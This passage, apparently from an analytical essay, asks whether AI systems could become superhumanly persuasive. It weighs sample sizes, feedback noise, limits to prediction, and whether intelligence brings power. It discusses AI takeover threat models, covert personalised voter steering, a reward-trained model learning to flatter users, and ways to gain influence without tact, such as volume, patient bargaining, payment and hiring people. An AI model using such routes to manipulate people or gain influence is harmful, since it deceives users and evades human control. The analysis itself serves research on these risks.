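|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| 2 points | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 5 points | 256 | 512 |
| 10 points | 64 | 128 |

The professional canvassers in the donation experiment had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. A canvasser could detect a 5-point difference between two tactics fairly early, but a whole career would be too short to detect a single 1-point difference, even if she could measure every listener's opinion before and after. A debater with 18 conversations, nine for each tactic, could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 points, twice the AI's entire effect. If these numbers are roughly right, people learn about large differences between persuasive tactics from experience but miss most of the small ones.

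A company with a popular chatbot could detect improvements too small for any human persuader to notice. Suppose it has 100 million conversations a day, one in a thousand concerns a disputed question, and the company measures the effect in one in a hundred of those. With 1,000 useful results a day, it could tell in 13 days whether a change makes a 1-point difference. It could then test hundreds of other small improvements, although they might not all add up when combined.

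The data also looks cheaper than the sceptic fears. The reward model in the 19-model study learned from 56,283 conversations, more than a canvasser would have in five careers. At an assumed £3 each, these would cost about £170,000, a small sum for a large AI company. But this practice increased persuasion by only about 2 points. The same money would buy far less practice at gaining someone's confidence over several months.

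### Whether the feedback is usable

Large numbers of conversations are useless if nobody knows which ones worked. If a company searched its records for chats in which a user begins by stating an opinion and ends by writing "you convinced me", it would miss most of the people who changed their minds, because they never announce it. It would also count some people who were only being polite or wanted to end the conversation. Annoyed users leave without comment. A model rewarded when users write "you convinced me" might learn to get them to write it, perhaps by flattering them, without changing what they think.

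Companies can partly solve this by assigning tactics at random and recording what people do, such as whether a customer buys something. If 2% of customers buy with one sales message and 2.2% with another, *s*² is about 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, and *d* is 0.002. Detecting the difference takes about 78,000 conversations per message, which a large online shop can have but a single salesperson never will. If the message that sells more also makes customers regret their purchases and stay away next year, the shop will learn the wrong lesson unless it keeps measuring for that long.

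The need to wait for results limits how fast a system can learn social skills through practice. In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argues that even the cleverest person needs years among other people to become competent, and that an AI with only humans to learn from would have to develop at a human pace. Running many copies of a system at once removes part of this constraint. If winning someone's trust takes three months, 6,400 copies could make as many attempts in that time as one person could make one after another in 1,600 years. But ten rounds of trial and revision would still take two and a half years, however many copies were running, because each round depends on the results of the last.

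Simulated people respond at once, and a model can repeat a conversation with the same simulated customer, changing only one sentence. This removes much of the noise and is impossible with a real customer. But practice can't correct an error in the simulation. If simulated customers respond to politeness 3 points more strongly than real ones do, a million conversations will produce a precise but wrong estimate. Something similar happened to the program that learned Diplomacy by playing against itself and then did badly with several people.

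Mixing the two kinds of practice works better. The reward model was in effect a crude simulated listener built from real conversations, and it helped models persuade real people. A system could practise mostly against such a listener and occasionally check the listener against people. This should work well for short text chats, where new measurements are easy to collect. For courtship or a long business partnership, there are far fewer complete records from which to build the simulated listener.

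### Is there a ceiling?

More practice helps only if there is more to learn. A bright child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. Chess leaves more room for skill, since a few people beat everybody else and machines beat them. One argument that persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses is that great skill tends to develop where rules are clear, success is easy to measure and chance matters little. Persuasion has none of these features, and its targets resist. Hypnotists succeed largely with people who want to be hypnotised. Above a fairly low standard, salespeople may owe more to finding the right customers and making many attempts than to talent. Most famous politicians rose once, in circumstances that suited them, and few are known to have done it repeatedly in different countries or periods.

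Lyndon Johnson is an obvious counterexample, since he was exceptionally good at getting his way with other politicians. But a few impressive careers cannot settle the matter, because chance alone would produce some. If a thousand politicians won or lost every election by coin toss, about 31 would win their first five.

Noisy results also don't imply a low ceiling on skill. The fast-writing AI was 8.2 points more persuasive than ordinary people. If we again assume a standard deviation of 20 points, a listener who talked to the AI moves further than one who talked to a person only about 61% of the time. In chess, that would be a small lead of about 80 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead gives an expected score of 91%. But if each side talks to 100 people and we compare the averages, the AI comes out ahead more than 99% of the time. Chance makes skill in persuasion hard to see and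 slow to learn, but somebody who talks to enough people still benefits from the skill.

The tie between the debaters and the slowed-down AI is better evidence for a ceiling. Two persuaders with such different backgrounds could well end up equal if both were near the limit of what a few short messages can achieve. The tie could also be a coincidence. Repeating the experiment with later models at the same length and speed would help to decide, because if there is a ceiling, those models would also tie with the debaters.

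Some people accept that persuasion has a ceiling when messages go to crowds but expect none in conversations with individuals. A politician has to say the same thing to everyone, or be so vague that everyone hears agreement. An AI could read everything a voter had ever posted, then spend 15 minutes in a private conversation raising the voter's existing concerns as if by chance. Experiments on personalisation have so far given little support to this idea. But they used only about ten facts about each person, far less information than ten years of messages would contain, so they have not tested the stronger version. That version may still fail, because voters who received contradictory assurances could compare them.

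### Limits to prediction

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes a more theoretical argument for a ceiling, starting from the physics of chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than guessing the usual weather for the time of year. Better measurements help only a little. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days, so making measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only ten days.

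Individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically. If the same is true of the brain as a whole, some human behaviour would be impossible to predict, however intelligent the predictor. Heninger and Johnson think this might make people harder to manipulate, especially if the aim is precise control over a long time. They acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether the whole brain is mostly chaotic, or how any chaos affects behaviour.

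When *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* appeared on the forum LessWrong, several readers replied that influence depends more on steering than on prediction. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but he keeps it where his flippers can reach it. In the example of the doubling error, correcting the error every day keeps it from growing beyond twice its starting size. Confidence tricksters likewise don't need to know what a victim will think next month, because they can adjust their approach when they speak to him tomorrow.

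This reply is convincing as long as contact continues. One reader concluded that if a system has to keep intervening, a stay in the countryside might be enough to free someone from its influence. Most persuasive effects do fade within months, although people forget arguments for reasons unrelated to chaos. Another reader noted that people can deliberately become unpredictable, for example by deciding at random, though few would want to make important decisions that way.

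Chaos also often leaves averages predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will be warmer than January. A campaign or a shop needs only averages, so limits on predicting individuals hardly affect it. Those limits matter more to someone who needs a particular person to do a particular thing.

Even where prediction has limits, people may be far from reaching them. Kaj Sotala argues this from research on human expertise in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose members perform well or badly. The good performers include weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges. The bad ones include psychiatrists, parole officers, personnel selectors, polygraph examiners and court judges. Most of the professions on the bad list involve judging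 people, and almost none on the good list do.

That could mean that people are hard to predict, or only that those who judge them rarely find out whether they were right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose joint work Sotala summarises, hold that skilled intuition needs both reliable cues and prompt, clear feedback. A parole officer learns how the prisoners she releases behave, but not how those she keeps in prison would have behaved. A machine with better records could improve on her judgement if the problem is missing feedback, but better records won't help much if the cues are weak, as they were for people trying to catch liars.

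Sotala's most encouraging example for machines is political forecasting, which many experts do badly. In a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, forecasters were scored from 0 to 2, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the best scored 0.07, roughly what they would get by always giving an 81% probability to the outcome that then happened. The questions had deadlines and clear answers, so forecasters received the feedback that most political experts lack. Political experts' results would have been a poor guide to how accurate forecasts could become. But nobody was trying to make the forecasts fail, whereas a customer who notices a sales technique may resist it.

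### Intelligence and influence

Even if the ceiling on social skill lies well above the best people, a more intelligent system might not get near it if intelligence has little to do with influence. Cegłowski gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could have spent his career studying feline motivation and still not talked his cat into a cat carrier. An AI on a server likewise has to talk people into things, and Cegłowski doubts that a mind very different from ours could think like a human any more than we can think like a cat.

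The comparison is misleading in two ways. Cats do not understand arguments or offers, and they have not written billions of pages about what they want, as people have. Language models learned from those pages. In the same talk, Cegłowski remarks that AI was succeeding by feeding huge amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks, which is how machines later learned to talk to us. People can also get cats into carriers by leaving the carrier open for a week with food inside, which takes more patience than understanding.

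His talk was a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* lists six things an AI would have to master to take over the world. Social manipulation is one of them, along with hacking and technology research. On this view, manipulation is a capability that a system can acquire like the others. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field of interest, so a machine that was hopeless with people would hardly qualify. But the machines that companies actually build may not fit this definition, and could transform physics while remaining mediocre at social skills.

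Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, disputes a different step. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust that get many people to work with you. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many fields, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and if it means skill with abstract ideas, we would expect physicists to run the world. His example is Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, whatever his talents. Patel considers games such as Diplomacy misleading because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning.

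Patel is right that intelligence does not automatically bring power, but neither does charm. His argument therefore makes tacit social skill look less necessary for power, as well as making intelligence look less sufficient. If authority matters most, a machine could gain influence without persuading anyone, because an institution hands it decisions about loans or staff. Patel also grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, and he expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways. One reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of such a mind, all pursuing the same goals, might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's, which no single person does.

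In a 2026 open letter to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment. Alexander answers the first objection at length. In 2022 critics noticed that models couldn't add one trophy to two, but later models learned to without any change in the general approach. Models that are best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and at forecasting politics, and he cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. He accepts that current systems are uneven but argues that if they keep improving, even their weakest abilities will eventually exceed ours.

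General ability carries over to persuasion, but slowly compared with the right post-training. By the 19-model study's estimate, even a thousandfold increase in training compute would add less than 5 points of persuasive effect, not much more than the gap that post-training seems to have opened between two versions of GPT-4o. Most of the tests behind Alexander's single factor have written answers, so they are weak evidence about skills that depend on hearing a hesitation or waiting for the right moment.

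Pinker's second objection is harder to answer by pointing to past progress. A system cannot work out by thought alone that a particular finance director hates being telephoned before ten. It has to ask somebody or find out by telephoning. But people face the same limit, and a system that can observe more conversations than any person, and remember them all, may end up knowing more about the finance director than most of her colleagues do. The sample-size calculation gives a rough idea of how much data this kind of knowledge requires. Anyone with a large platform can easily learn general facts about how people respond, but facts about one person remain hard to learn because there is only one of her to observe and she will not take part in 256 conversations.

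### Getting by without tact

Claim 4, that a machine without social skill would be limited among people, depends on what else the machine has. The simplest substitute for social skill is volume. Suppose a charming fundraiser speaks to 50 people a week and wins over one in five, or 520 a year. A clumsy system that writes to a million people and wins over one in a thousand gets 1,000. Volume works when any donor or customer will do, but hardly at all when a particular person has to agree.

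People can also adapt to a greater volume of text. *AI #156 Part 2*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, quotes an employment lawyer who says the workplace grievances she receives used to be the length of an email but can now run to about 30 pages. She suspects that people are using AI to write them. Recipients can use AI to condense them. If everyone does this, long complaints will stop impressing anyone, and the advantage will return to people with a good case or a good relationship with the reader.

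The same newsletter cites the writer Patrick McKenzie's observation that many institutions have to act when they receive the right words in the right order. A customer who knows the correct legal phrase may get her money back from a bank without being pleasant. Such phrases are explicit knowledge, but until now few people knew them or bothered to use them. An AI system that has learned them all needs less tact wherever a procedure decides the outcome.

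Patience can be worth a surprising amount in bargaining. Return to the car whose sale creates a gain of 2,000 to divide. In a standard model, the two sides take turns to make offers, and each loses something by waiting for another round. Suppose a person loses 10% of the value of a deal per round and a machine loses 1%. Let *x* be the machine's share of the gain when it makes the offer, and *y* the person's share when he does. Each has to leave the other just as much as the other would get by refusing and making the next offer:

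1 − *x* = 0.9*y* and 1 − *y* = 0.99*x*.

Solving these gives *x* = 0.1/0.109, or about 92%. The machine would keep about 1,835 of the 2,000 if it made the first offer, or about 1,050 if it were as impatient as the person. It needs no charm to do this, but the model assumes that each side knows the other's limit and impatience. A perceptive negotiator gets that information from hesitations. The seller may also have another buyer, and the machine's owner may need the car by Monday.

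A system with money can make up for failing to read people by paying more. In the car sale, missing the seller's hesitation cost the buyer 300, which would annoy a private person but matter little to a wealthy company. Payment works for goods and labour, but paying a judge for a ruling is a crime, and money can't buy affection, though it may get someone to feign it convincingly.

Finally, a system can hire people who have the skill it lacks. The organisers of romance scams already rely on other people to win their victims' trust. An AI that ran a legitimate business could employ good negotiators, as socially awkward company founders do. Shanteau lists personnel selectors among the experts who perform poorly, but the AI could judge the people it hired by their results. With the same assumptions as before, it would take 256 conversations each to find out which of two fundraisers was better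 by 5 points. Employees can refuse an order or report it to the police, so hiring people to do something harmful is riskier than hiring them for legitimate work.

All these substitutes are weakest against someone who cannot be replaced or paid, is in no hurry, and can ask a friend for advice before deciding.
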